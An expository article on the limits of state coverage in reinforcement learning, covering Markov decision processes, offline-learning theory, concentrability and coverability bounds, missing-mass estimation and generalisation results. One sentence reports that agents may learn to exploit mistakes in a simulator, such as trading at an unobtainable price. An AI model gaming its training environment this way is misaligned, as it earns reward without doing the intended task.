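# Why reinforcement learning training cannot cover every situation an agent will meet

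## What training shows an agent, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. Its best-known product is AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists other uses in recommendation systems, marketplaces, industrial operations and the later stages of training language models. Researchers agree that in all of these cases the program meets only a small share of the possible situations during training, but they disagree about how much this matters.

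### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent takes an action based on the env­ironment's current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward is the result of the game (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. A trajectory is one run of states, actions and rewards from start to finish, and the return is the total reward along it. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return.

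A Markov decision process combines these pieces in one mathematical model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A trajectory with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … has the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the plain total when γ is 1. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied, at every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. Because the policy is part of that product, changing it changes which situations the agent is likely to meet, whereas a program that sorts photographs does not affect which photographs it receives.

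The Markov condition is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state must therefore contain everything about the agent's situation that affects what happens next. Plaat points out that even a chess position does not meet this requirement, because the rules against repetition depend on earlier moves. In practice, many agents see only part of the state. A trader, for example, sees prices but not other traders' plans.

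*Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026) treats investment as a problem of this kind. At the close of each trading day, the agent chooses how to divide a portfolio among a set of assets. The portfolio then earns the next day's return, minus trading costs that rise with the amount bought and sold.

### Where experience comes from

An agent can learn from recorded history, from a simulator or from live trials.

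Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. No clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold long histories of what doctors did and how patients fared. These records show real outcomes, but only for the actions that doctors took. The learner has to guess the results of other actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that it cannot test those guesses by trying the actions. Levine and colleagues argue that offline learning cannot avoid such guesses, because a policy has to depart from the recorded behaviour somewhere to improve on it. If the record never reaches the situations where rewards are high, the learner may have no way to discover them.

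Market data are unusual because developers can replay old prices to an agent that trades in small amounts and work out what any set of holdings would have earned, assuming the agent's own orders would not have moved the market. That assumption fails for large orders. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) notes that historical data do not contain the prices and order queues that would have followed a different large trade. Whatever the size of the orders, the record also contains only one path of prices for each day, as Bendatu and Lu point out.

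A simulator removes these restrictions. Rawat uses "simulator omnipotence" to describe researchers who own the process that generates their data and can therefore try any action and produce millions of trajectories with almost no extra effort. In Go, the simulator is exact because it consists of the rules of the game. Elsewhere, it contains only what its builders knew and thought to include, and an agent may learn to exploit their mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* gives the example of an agent that learns to trade at a price nobody could have obtained in real time.

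The real environment responds to the agent's own actions only in live trials. Levine and colleagues write that these trials are expensive in robotics, education and health care, and dangerous in health care and driving. A live trial also shows only one outcome for one action, and nobody can go back to the same moment and try another.

### Counting the states of a small market

Suppose a trading agent follows ten assets. Every minute it sorts each asset's latest price move into one of five classes: sharp fall, small fall, no change, small rise, or sharp rise. For each asset, it holds a bet on a rise, a bet on a fall, or nothing. Each asset then has 5 × 3 = 15 possible conditions, and the ten assets together have 15¹⁰, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹, possible states.

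A trading day on the US stock market has 390 minutes, the figure that *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses in its trading experiment, and a year has about 252 trading days. Ten years of one-minute data therefore give 390 × 252 × 10 = 982,800 steps. Even if every minute brought a new state, the agent would meet fewer than two in every million possible states. At that rate, visiting each state once would take nearly six million years of trading. An agent that acts once a day, like Bendatu and Lu's, gets 2,520 steps from the same ten years.

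The calculation understates possible coverage because the agent chooses its own holdings. If its orders do not move prices, developers can pair every recorded minute with all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of holdings. Only the market's part of the state then has to come from the data. That part has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and ten years of data could contain up to a tenth of them. Assuming that orders do not move prices therefore raises the maximum coverage by a factor of nearly 60,000.

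It is also too generous, and by a larger margin. Few traders would believe that the next minute's price moves depend only on the last minute's. If the moves of the minute before also matter, the market's part alone has 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations, and the record holds at most one in a hundred million of them. The record covers even less of what could happen next. Ten assets can move in 5¹⁰ ways in one minute, so over five minutes there are 5⁵⁰, or about 10³⁵, possible market paths from any given starting point, and history contains only one of them.

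Collecting more data cannot close a gap of that size. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that full assurance of a reinforcement learning system would require exploring every state-action pair. The small market above has 59,049 possible new sets of holdings to choose from in each state, which gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

Still, a raw count treats every state alike, and most of these states may be so improbable, or so similar to their neighbours, that missing them does no harm. Coverage, or how well the training data include the situations that are important for acting well, matters more. Theorists measure it with quantities such as concentrability, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the data contain it.

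### Why a gap in training is hard to notice

If a policy were a table with one row for each state, an unseen state would be an empty row, and the agent could stop there and ask for help. For large problems, such a table would not fit in any memory, so developers use a neural network instead. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and it has far fewer weights than there are states. Training sets the weights so that the outputs are good for the examples the agent has met, but the same weights also produce an output for every other input. Plaat says that this lets a network place unseen states in some "(hopefully appropriate)" value or class. The "hopefully" matters because that value or class may be wrong. Large problems are tractable only because the network can answer in new states, but its output has the same form whether the extrapolation is sound or baseless.

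A neural network can be highly confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves this for a common type of classifier, built from units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Far from the training data, the network's output scores change linearly as the input moves outward in a straight line, so the top score's lead over the others generally keeps growing. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities turns a large lead into near certainty. In almost every direction, the network's confidence therefore gets as close to 100% as one likes if the input is far enough away. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, where pixel values have a fixed range.

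A network's design can change this behaviour. *XQCfD* (2026) studies agents that first imitate demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. It describes a network's predictions outside its training data as undefined, and proposes a policy network that, unlike an ordinary one, chooses actions uniformly at random in unfamiliar states.

An agent can therefore fail without warning in conditions its training did not cover. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robots may fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions, and that it is often unclear which conditions count as familiar, especially when a policy starts from a model pretrained on internet data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes "silent performance degradation" when sensors, motors or surroundings change undetected. The problem can also compound. *Action-Conditioned Transition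 Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same three researchers, explains that each action determines the next state and so influences everything the agent observes afterwards, and that an agent unable to identify a shift keeps acting outside the conditions it trained for.

### Three kinds of unseen situation

"Unseen" covers situations that have little in common, and people who disagree about coverage often have different ones in mind.

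Some unseen situations are new combinations of familiar parts. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can probably make one with onions and carrots. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a more exact example. An agent trains in simulated worlds where either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values the agent has seen, but never together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training ranges, and the survey treats it as a harder problem. Most of the unseen states in the ten-asset market are combinations, because the agent has seen each asset do each of the five things many times, but never in that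 arrangement.

Other situations are rare events under unchanged rules. The process that produced the training data could have produced them but happened not to. An event that occurs on average once in a million trading minutes, and is equally likely in each minute, has a 37% chance of being absent from the ten-year record. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the rarity of safety-critical events, in an environment with so many variables, is the root cause of the safety problem in driverless cars. A developer also cannot tell from the data alone how much is missing. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved that, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, no method can learn the total probability of the outcomes absent from a sample to within a given percentage of its true value.

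The remaining kind is a change in the environment's rules. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) use the term "distributional shift" only for such changes, for example in how actions lead to new states, how the agent observes those states, or how it earns rewards. They treat poor coverage separately, because a policy may reach regions that its dataset barely contains while the environment works exactly as before.

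*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) isolates a change of this sort. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The task is to turn the whole row to 0 within 32 steps. Training and testing use different hidden rules, but the agent's view, possible actions and goal stay the same. All seven learning algorithms in the main comparison succeeded less often under the new rules, and the best one's success rate fell from 8.2% of episodes to 5.6%. The task is hard even when the rule is known, and a planner that had the true rule and a limited search budget succeeded in 18.7% of episodes.

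Bendatu and Lu note that expected returns, volatility and the links between assets also change as the economy and the market evolve. A market regime is a period in which these follow a fairly stable pattern.

Collecting more data under the same rules will eventually capture a rare event, but it won't show an agent what happens under new rules. Whether a change counts as an unfamiliar state or a change in the rules depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes gravity, a change in gravity is just another unfamiliar state under fixed rules. Market regimes could be treated the same way given a complete list of them, which nobody has.

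### What the dispute is about

Incomplete coverage is a matter of arithmetic, and no one contests it. People disagree about its importance and about the remedy, and five views run through the literature:

- An agent deserves trust only where its training data reach, because no algorithm can replace missing experience.
- Situations share so much structure that skill learned in a few of them carries over to a great many others, which makes full coverage unnecessary.
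- Simulators can supply the situations that the real record lacks.
- Agents must go on learning after deployment, because the world will keep producing conditions that no training set anticipated.
- Agents should act cautiously where their training was thin, and if need be hand control to a person or to a simpler system known to be safe.

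## The view that an agent can only be trusted where its data reach

This view has its strongest support in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record it cannot add to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic argument. Two environments may differ only in one state, where every action earns +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, while all other rewards are zero. A policy that often visits this state is good in one environment and bad in the other, and the learner can tell which environment it is in only from a recorded visit. If the state makes up one in a thousand observations, the learner needs about a thousand observations, on average, to see it once. Until then both environments produce the same data, so a better algorithm would not help.

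Since the early 2000s, theorists have been studying how much data coverage a learner needs and whether prior knowledge of the problem can make up for gaps in the data.

### Measuring coverage

The occupancy of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each situation. Write d(s, a) for the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s and takes action a at a given time step, and μ(s, a) for the frequency of the same pair in the data. The ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) is 1 where policy and data agree, and large where the policy goes often and the data seldom do. Concentrability, in the definition that Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) use in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, is the supremum of this ratio over all policies, time steps and state-action pairs:

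C = sup d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A small C means that the data cover every place that any policy under consideration could reach. This is a demanding condition. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remark that nobody should expect much data on cars driving off cliffs. The smallest C that any dataset could achieve is the environment's coverability.

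*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker requirement. Its C* is the same ratio for the optimal policy alone, with occupancy averaged over time and later steps weighted less. C* is 1 if the data come from an expert who acts optimally. The data no longer have to cover bad policies, so they can leave out the cliff.

Suppose a fund has 10,000 days of records and was in crisis on ten of them, meaning that losses had left it without enough cash to meet its lenders' demands. Crises were rare because the managers borrowed little. The policy to be learned borrows more and will spend 5% of its days in crisis. The crisis state has a frequency of 0.001 in the data and 0.05 under the policy, so the ratio is 50.

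The learner has only ten observations of that 5%. If daily returns in a crisis have a standard deviation of 5%, the average of ten independent days has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Because crises make up a twentieth of the policy's days, an error of that size shifts its estimated annual return by about 20 percentage points. A 10,000-day record of the new policy itself would contain about 500 crisis days, which would reduce the shift to under 3 points. Ten consecutive days of one crisis would provide less information than ten independent days.

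The ratio applies to actions too. If the managers sold assets on eight of the ten days and borrowed on the other two, a policy that always borrows in a crisis has a ratio of 0.05/0.0002, or 250. If the record contains no crisis, the ratio is infinite.

Sparse data also bias an agent towards options that look better than they are. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a choice between one option that always gives a reward of ½ and several others that give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If one of the poor options appears in the record only once and happened to give 1, it has the highest average. They prove that, for any record of 500 or more observations, there is a problem of this type in which picking the highest average loses nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though over 90% of the data come from the best option. In problems with many steps, as Golowich and Moitra explain,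 the learned policy will then steer towards situations whose value is overestimated. Pessimistic algorithms counter this by lowering their estimates for whatever is rare in the data, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove their guarantees for an algorithm of this kind.

### What a mismatch costs

Their main result concerns the shortfall, meaning the expected return of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let there be S states and N recorded steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most the smaller of

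1/(1 − γ) and √( S·C* / ((1 − γ)⁵·N) ).

The first quantity is the largest possible return. The second contains C* and N as a ratio, so offsetting a mismatch 50 times worse takes 50 times as much data.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. For any algorithm, some environment with the given C* produces a shortfall on the order of S/((1 − γ)²·N) + √( S·(C* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³·N) ), again capped at the largest possible return. With 100 states, a γ of 0.9 and a C* of 50, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most a tenth of the maximum return takes about 500 million steps, and even the best algorithm needs about 5 million in the worst environment. These figures are rough orders of magnitude because they leave out constants, but both are far larger than the fund's 10,000 steps.

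If C* is infinite, so is the square root, and the guarantee reduces to the fact that the shortfall cannot exceed the largest possible return, which is true of any policy. The lower limit rises to the same order, so however long the record, there is some environment in which the learned policy misses a constant fraction of the return it could have earned. The policy may still do well in the environment at hand, by luck or because a crisis happens to resemble ordinary days, but the data give no grounds for relying on it.

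Some guarantees hold even when C* is infinite. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their arguments work for any comparison policy, so with enough data the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. The data always cover the fund managers' own policy, since its ratio to its own record is 1. If the record also covers a somewhat bolder policy that rarely ends in crisis, the learner can nearly match that policy too.

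*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, is more pessimistic, stating that consistent improvement on the recorded behaviour is impossible from offline data alone without a bound on C* "or a similar quantity". The two statements are compatible if coverage of some better policy counts as a similar quantity. Where even that coverage is missing, the survey recommends estimating a range for a policy's value, wide enough to reflect the gap, instead of presenting any policy as near-optimal.

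The best policy is also allowed to leave the data occasionally. If it spends at most a share ξ of its time in uncovered situations, the ratio has to be finite only for the covered ones, and the shortfall grows by an amount that depends on ξ. For a fund with no recorded crisis, ξ is 5%. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a wrong move in a crisis costs a day's return or the whole fund.

### Knowing the form of the answer

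So far each state has been a separate row in a table. In practice the learner fits a formula, usually for a value function, which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. One might hope that a learner that knows the form of this function would not need full coverage.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) studied offline learning under favorable conditions. The learner has k features for every state-action pair, the value function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and the data vary as evenly as possible across all of them. In a one-step problem, ordinary regression can then find the weights from a modest number of examples and predict well for any new input. But they proved that over H steps, the learner may need on the order of (k/2)^H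 observations.

Their proof builds an environment with H levels. Each level has m = k/2 ordinary states and one special state, and the data contain only the ordinary ones. From any state, one of the two actions leads to the special state on the next level. The argument then runs backwards from the last level:

1. The features of a special state are the sum of the features of the m ordinary states on its level, divided by √m. Since values are weighted sums of features, the special state is worth √m times as much as an ordinary one.
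2. An ordinary state one level earlier leads to this special state and earns nothing on the way, so it is worth the same enlarged amount. The special state beside it is worth √m times more again.
3. Over all H levels, the value grows by a factor of m^(H/2).
4. On the last level, the ordinary states pay +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. If the coin is fair, the whole environment is worth nothing. If it is biased so that the average payoff is m^(−H/2), the starting state is worth 1.
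5. The data are the same in both cases apart from the coin, and detecting so small a bias takes about m^H tosses.

The environment has only 110 states, but with 20 features and ten steps, the learner has to detect an average payoff of one part in 100,000, which takes about ten billion observations.

A single recorded visit to a special state on an early level would reveal the answer, so the difficulty still comes from a gap in the data. Knowing the form of the answer lets the learner extrapolate into the gap, but each step of extrapolation magnifies the error of the one before. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, likewise interprets the bound as showing that strong assumptions about the formula cannot replace coverage. Wang and colleagues also show that learning becomes feasible again when the policy stays close to the data. Their bound on the squared error multiplies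 together one mismatch factor for each step, so a factor of 2 at each of ten steps raises the bound 1,024-fold.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) describes a different family of problems, in which failure cannot be blamed on a poor choice of data, as it could be when the data left out the special states. An adviser who knows the family, but not which member is the real problem, picks the best possible set of situations to record. For each one, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many observations.

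In Zanette's environment, one action gives a certain reward of ½ and ends the run. Every other action is a direction in a k-dimensional space, and its reward is zero unless the direction lies within a narrow cone around a hidden target. In half of the environments, choosing a direction inside the cone can be worth up to 1. In the other half, the cone contains no reward, so the certain ½ is best. Data from outside the cone are identical in both cases, and there are far too many possible cones for a dataset fixed in advance to include a point in each. The dataset would need more than ten trillion points by Zanette's formula with 21 dimensions and a discount factor γ of 0.99.

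An agent that can run its own trials needs to try only 22 policies. The chance of getting another turn after an action depends on how close the action's direction is to the target, so the agent can locate the target in a few trials and use one more to check whether the prize is there. The result therefore supports the view for agents limited to a fixed dataset, but weakens it for agents that can run their own trials.

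### Good coverage can still fail

In both of these constructions, the data miss something important, and more coverage would solve the problem if anyone could supply it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed that learning can require many observations even with good coverage. Their problems have a concentrability of at most 16, which means the data cover everything any policy can reach well. The learner also knows that the true value function is one of two candidates, but it still needs a number of observations that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

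The agent has one real decision. Action 1 leads to a known payoff of 3/8. Action 2 leads at random to one of many intermediate states, and from there to a payoff of 1 or to nothing. But the data mix these states with others that look just like them and that the agent can never reach. The unreachable states lead to nothing or to an end state, Z, whose payoff the data never show. There are two kinds of world (payoffs here leave out discounting):

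| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states the agent can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to the payoff of 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded moves from intermediate states that end in the payoff of 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share that end in nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
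| Value of action 2, against 3/8 for action 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The right decision differs between the worlds, but the overall frequencies in the data are identical. Z yields a reward of 1/3 in World 1 and 1 in World 2, so all intermediate states within a world have the same value, and neither candidate value function shows which ones are reachable. The data include some first moves, each of which identifies one reachable state. But the learner must encounter that state again to find out where it leads, and with enough states this hardly ever happens.

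Foster and colleagues use the term over-coverage for this problem, in which the data include situations that no policy could reach. A hospital's records would have the same problem if they included, unmarked, many patients of a kind that it never admits. Concentrability cannot detect over-coverage because it measures only whether reachable situations are too rare in the data. The data requirement grows slowly, with the cube root of the number of states, so a billion states give a figure of only about a thousand, which a small constant reduces further. But it grows without limit, whereas an agent that could try action 2 for itself would need a number of trials that does not depend on the number of states.

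Real records come from real behaviour, so they cannot contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues address this with a second construction, which stacks several layers of the same puzzle. The agent can now reach every state, but its probability of reaching the revealing one roughly halves with each layer. The result is weaker, because the number of observations required is now limited by the smallest of three quantities, one of which is 2^(C/32), where C is the concentrability. This quantity is 4 when C is 64 and passes a million only when C reaches about 640. For data from real behaviour, the theorem is therefore alarming only where coverage is already mediocre.

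Foster and colleagues assumed that the learner sees separate steps, and left open whether records of whole trajectories would help. Jia and colleagues showed that, for estimating a given policy's value, whole trajectories do not help in the worst case. The data required can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though concentrability grows only modestly. When the candidate functions give two states the same value and neither state recurs in the data, the learner can do no better than treat them as one, and coverage that was good for the separate states can be very poor for the merged ones.

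### Estimating what the record has missed

A developer cannot compute C* from a record, because it depends on the occupancy of an optimal policy that nobody has found yet. But the developer can estimate the record's missing mass, which is the total probability of the situations that do not appear in it. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of situations that occur exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 300 of 10,000 recorded situations occurred exactly once, the chance that the next one is new is about 3%.

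If one of the 10,000 observations is removed at random, there is a 3% chance that its situation does not appear among the other 9,999, because this happens only if the observation is one of the 300 whose situation was seen once. The next observation should be much like a removed one, so it should also have about a 3% chance of being a new situation, provided that observations are independent and come from a stable source. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of this estimate at about 0.6 divided by the number of observations. For 10,000 observations, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

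That accuracy is enough for a missing mass of 3% but useless for one of 0.01%. This is consistent with Mossel and Ohannessian's proof that no method can guarantee a small relative error in estimating the missing mass. If nothing in a record occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against concluding that nothing is missing.

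The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides situations. In the ten-asset market, most combinations of price moves over two successive minutes would occur at most once, so the estimate would be close to 100%. With a few broad classes such as "calm" and "crisis", it would be close to zero.

More importantly for an agent, the estimate applies to the behaviour that produced the data, and a new policy may encounter unseen situations more often. Concentrability limits how much more often, by bounding the ratio of a situation's probability under the new policy to its probability in the data. If the unseen situations have a combined probability of 3% in the data, a policy whose ratio never exceeds 5 spends at most 15% of its time in them. If the ratio can reach 50, the policy could spend all its time in them. The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless unseen situations from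 dangerous ones.

### How far the theory supports the view

The lower bounds describe worst cases. Each algorithm fails in some environment, but the environments in the proofs are contrived, with values that grow at exactly the wrong rate or hidden groups of states that look alike. An ordinary problem may have no such features.

Favourable theorems also exist, and most assume a condition called Bellman completeness. Many algorithms estimate values backwards, adding the reward of one step to the estimated value of the next state. Completeness means that applying this operation to any function the learner can represent gives another function it can represent. Xie and colleagues cite the standard result that completeness and good concentrability together make learning feasible, with an amount of data that does not depend on the number of states.

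In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that completeness is not always enough with the weaker C*. In their example, two opening moves have almost the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. One leads to a state where the data show the right action, and the other to a state where the rewarding action never appears in the data. A learner can estimate both values almost exactly and still be unable to tell which move is safe. Learning becomes feasible again if the best action is clearly better than the next best. For value functions that are weighted sums of features, Golowich and Moitra give an algorithm that needs only completeness and does about as well as any policy the data cover well.

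A developer usually cannot check whether completeness holds. Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to the set a learner can choose from can break it, so a larger network may be more likely both to contain the right answer and to violate the condition. This supports a careful version of the view. An agent may well act sensibly beyond its data, and the theorems do not rule this out, but a developer cannot establish from the data alone that it will. The view goes too far if it treats every unrecorded state as equally unknown. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so by a literal count nearly every image a driverless car receives is uncovered, including images of an empty road on a clear day.

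In another respect, the theory overstates how far an agent can be trusted, because all of these results compare the policy with the data inside one environment whose rules stay fixed. If the fund's lenders start to demand cash sooner, the ten recorded crisis days reflect terms that no longer apply, but the ratio calculated from them is still 50. Even a C* of 1 in the old environment would guarantee nothing in the new one. If the lenders' terms count as part of the state, there are no data for the new state, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is again only that the fund cannot lose more than there was to earn.

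## The view that shared structure makes full coverage unnecessary

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A program that played a billion games against itself, at 300 moves a game, would see at most 3 × 10¹¹ of them, or fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁸. Programs trained by self-play still play far better than any human, although researchers have found ways to beat some of the strongest programs. Playing Go well therefore does not require visiting a sizeable share of its positions.

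People who hold this view conclude that the number of states is the wrong measure of how much an agent must learn. Many states differ only in details that don't affect what the agent should do, and a single rule can give the right action in many states that differ in relevant ways. The agent has to learn the relevant distinctions and the rules, and there may be few of either. The lower bounds for offline learning don't rule this out, because they concern worst cases and agents limited to a fixed record.

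### Coverability

Xie and colleagues quantified part of this idea with a measure called coverability, written K here. It builds on concentrability, which is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. Coverability is the smallest concentrability that any dataset could have, even one designed by somebody with complete knowledge of the environment. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies under consideration, not on any particular dataset.

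There is a simpler way to calculate it. For every state-action pair, take the highest probability with which any policy could be there at time step h. Add these probabilities up over all pairs, and use the time step with the largest total:

K = maxₕ Σ sup dₕ(s, a)

The ideal dataset contains each state-action pair in proportion to the highest probability that any policy gives it. The ratio of a policy's probability for a pair to that pair's frequency in the data then never exceeds the sum of these highest probabilities. No dataset can guarantee a lower limit, because its frequencies must sum to 1.

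Two environments with the same number of states can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between left and right, and every sequence of choices leads to a different final state. For each of the 2²⁰ final states, some policy reaches it with certainty, so with two actions in each state, K is 2²¹, or about two million. Now suppose the choices have no effect and chance picks one of the same final states with equal probability. Every policy then reaches each state with probability 1/2²⁰, so the highest probabilities sum to 1 and, with two actions in each state, K is 2.

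Many environments with rich observations are closer to the second case. In a block MDP, the agent receives one of a vast number of possible observations, such as screen images from a video game, but a few hidden states determine what happens next. Each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state. For example, a game might have two actions and four hidden states, depending on whether a door is open and whether the player has the key. Because the background keeps changing, each hidden state can appear as any of a billion equally likely images. The agent therefore faces 4 billion observed states and 8 billion state-action pairs. But no policy can reach a particular image with a probability above one in a billion, so the billion images of one hidden state together add at most 1 to K for each action. With four hidden states and two actions, K is at most 8.

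Parts of the state that the agent cannot influence do not raise K either, even if they follow patterns over time. For example, a trader in a single asset might be able to bet on a rise, bet on a fall, or hold nothing, with orders that do not move the price. The trader has three possible current holdings and three possible new ones, so K is at most 9, no matter how varied the price history is.

### What low coverability guarantees

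Xie and colleagues proved that an agent running its own trials can learn from an amount of experience that depends on coverability and not on the number of states. They measure performance by regret, which is the agent's total shortfall against the best policy over T runs. If the return of a run lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ constant × H × √( K · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T )

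H is the number of steps in a run, and |F| is the number of candidate value functions the learner chooses among. Because |F| appears only inside a logarithm, adding many more candidates increases the regret only slightly. The regret, or total shortfall, over T runs grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per run shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

If a run of the game with the door lasts ten steps and the learner chooses among a million candidates, an average shortfall of 0.1 takes about 1.1 million runs, leaving out the constant and the smaller logarithms. The agent sees about 11 million images in those runs, less than 0.3% of the 4 billion. If K were 8 billion, the same formula would give about 10¹⁵ runs.

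The algorithm behind the bound keeps every candidate that fits the data so far and follows the one that predicts the highest return. The agent then either does well or collects evidence that the prediction was wrong. The proof treats a state-action pair as unfamiliar until the agent's past policies have visited it often enough relative to its share of the ideal dataset. Over all of training, the expected number of unfamiliar encounters at any given time step of a run is at most 2K. In the game, that limit is 16 encounters at each of the ten steps, however many runs the agent makes. For familiar pairs, the fit to past data limits how wrong a surviving candidate can be.

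This result does not help the fund with ten recorded crisis days. Low coverability means that a good dataset exists, but an agent that must learn from a fixed record may not have one.

The guarantee also applies only to average return. A market crash that occurs in one run in a million, and that the agent cannot influence, does not increase K. Even complete failure in the crash would lower the average return by at most a millionth, so an agent can satisfy the bound without having learned anything about crashes.

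Coverability also does not explain the success in Go. Against an opponent whose replies are fixed, an agent can steer the game into billions of different positions with its first five moves. If every policy is allowed, each of these positions adds at least 1 to the sum. Go resembles the 20 choices between left and right in this respect. Go programs must get their skill from rules that hold across positions that really differ.

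### From small problems to large ones

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) tested whether an agent can learn such rules on small problems and apply them to larger ones. They used ten families of planning problems, called domains, in which the outcome of every action is certain. The agent receives the goal and a list of facts about the objects in the current state, such as that block A is on block B. Its policy is a graph neural network, which passes information between related objects and uses the same weights however many objects there are. The network scores possible next states instead of named actions, because the available actions change with the objects.

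The table shows results for one of two training algorithms, with the agent always moving to the highest-scoring next state it had not yet visited.

| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks: build one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Blocks: build several towers | small sets of blocks | up to 20 blocks | 26 of 26 |
| Gripper: move balls between rooms | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
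| Miconic: run a lift | up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall: visit cells of a grid | up to 3×3 or 4×2 | 4×4 to 10×10 | 24 of 24 |
| Delivery: carry packages across a grid | smaller state spaces | larger state spaces | 24 of 24 |
| Reward: collect rewards among obstacles | grids 3–10 wide | grids 15–25 wide | 12 of 15 |
| Grid: find keys and open doors | smaller state spaces | larger state spaces | 11 of 14 |
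| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Logistics: trucks and aeroplanes | smaller state spaces | larger state spaces | 8 of 22 |

Seven blocks can be arranged in towers in 37,633 ways, and 17 blocks in about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ ways. The agent solved every test, although its training had covered none of the larger arrangements as individual states.

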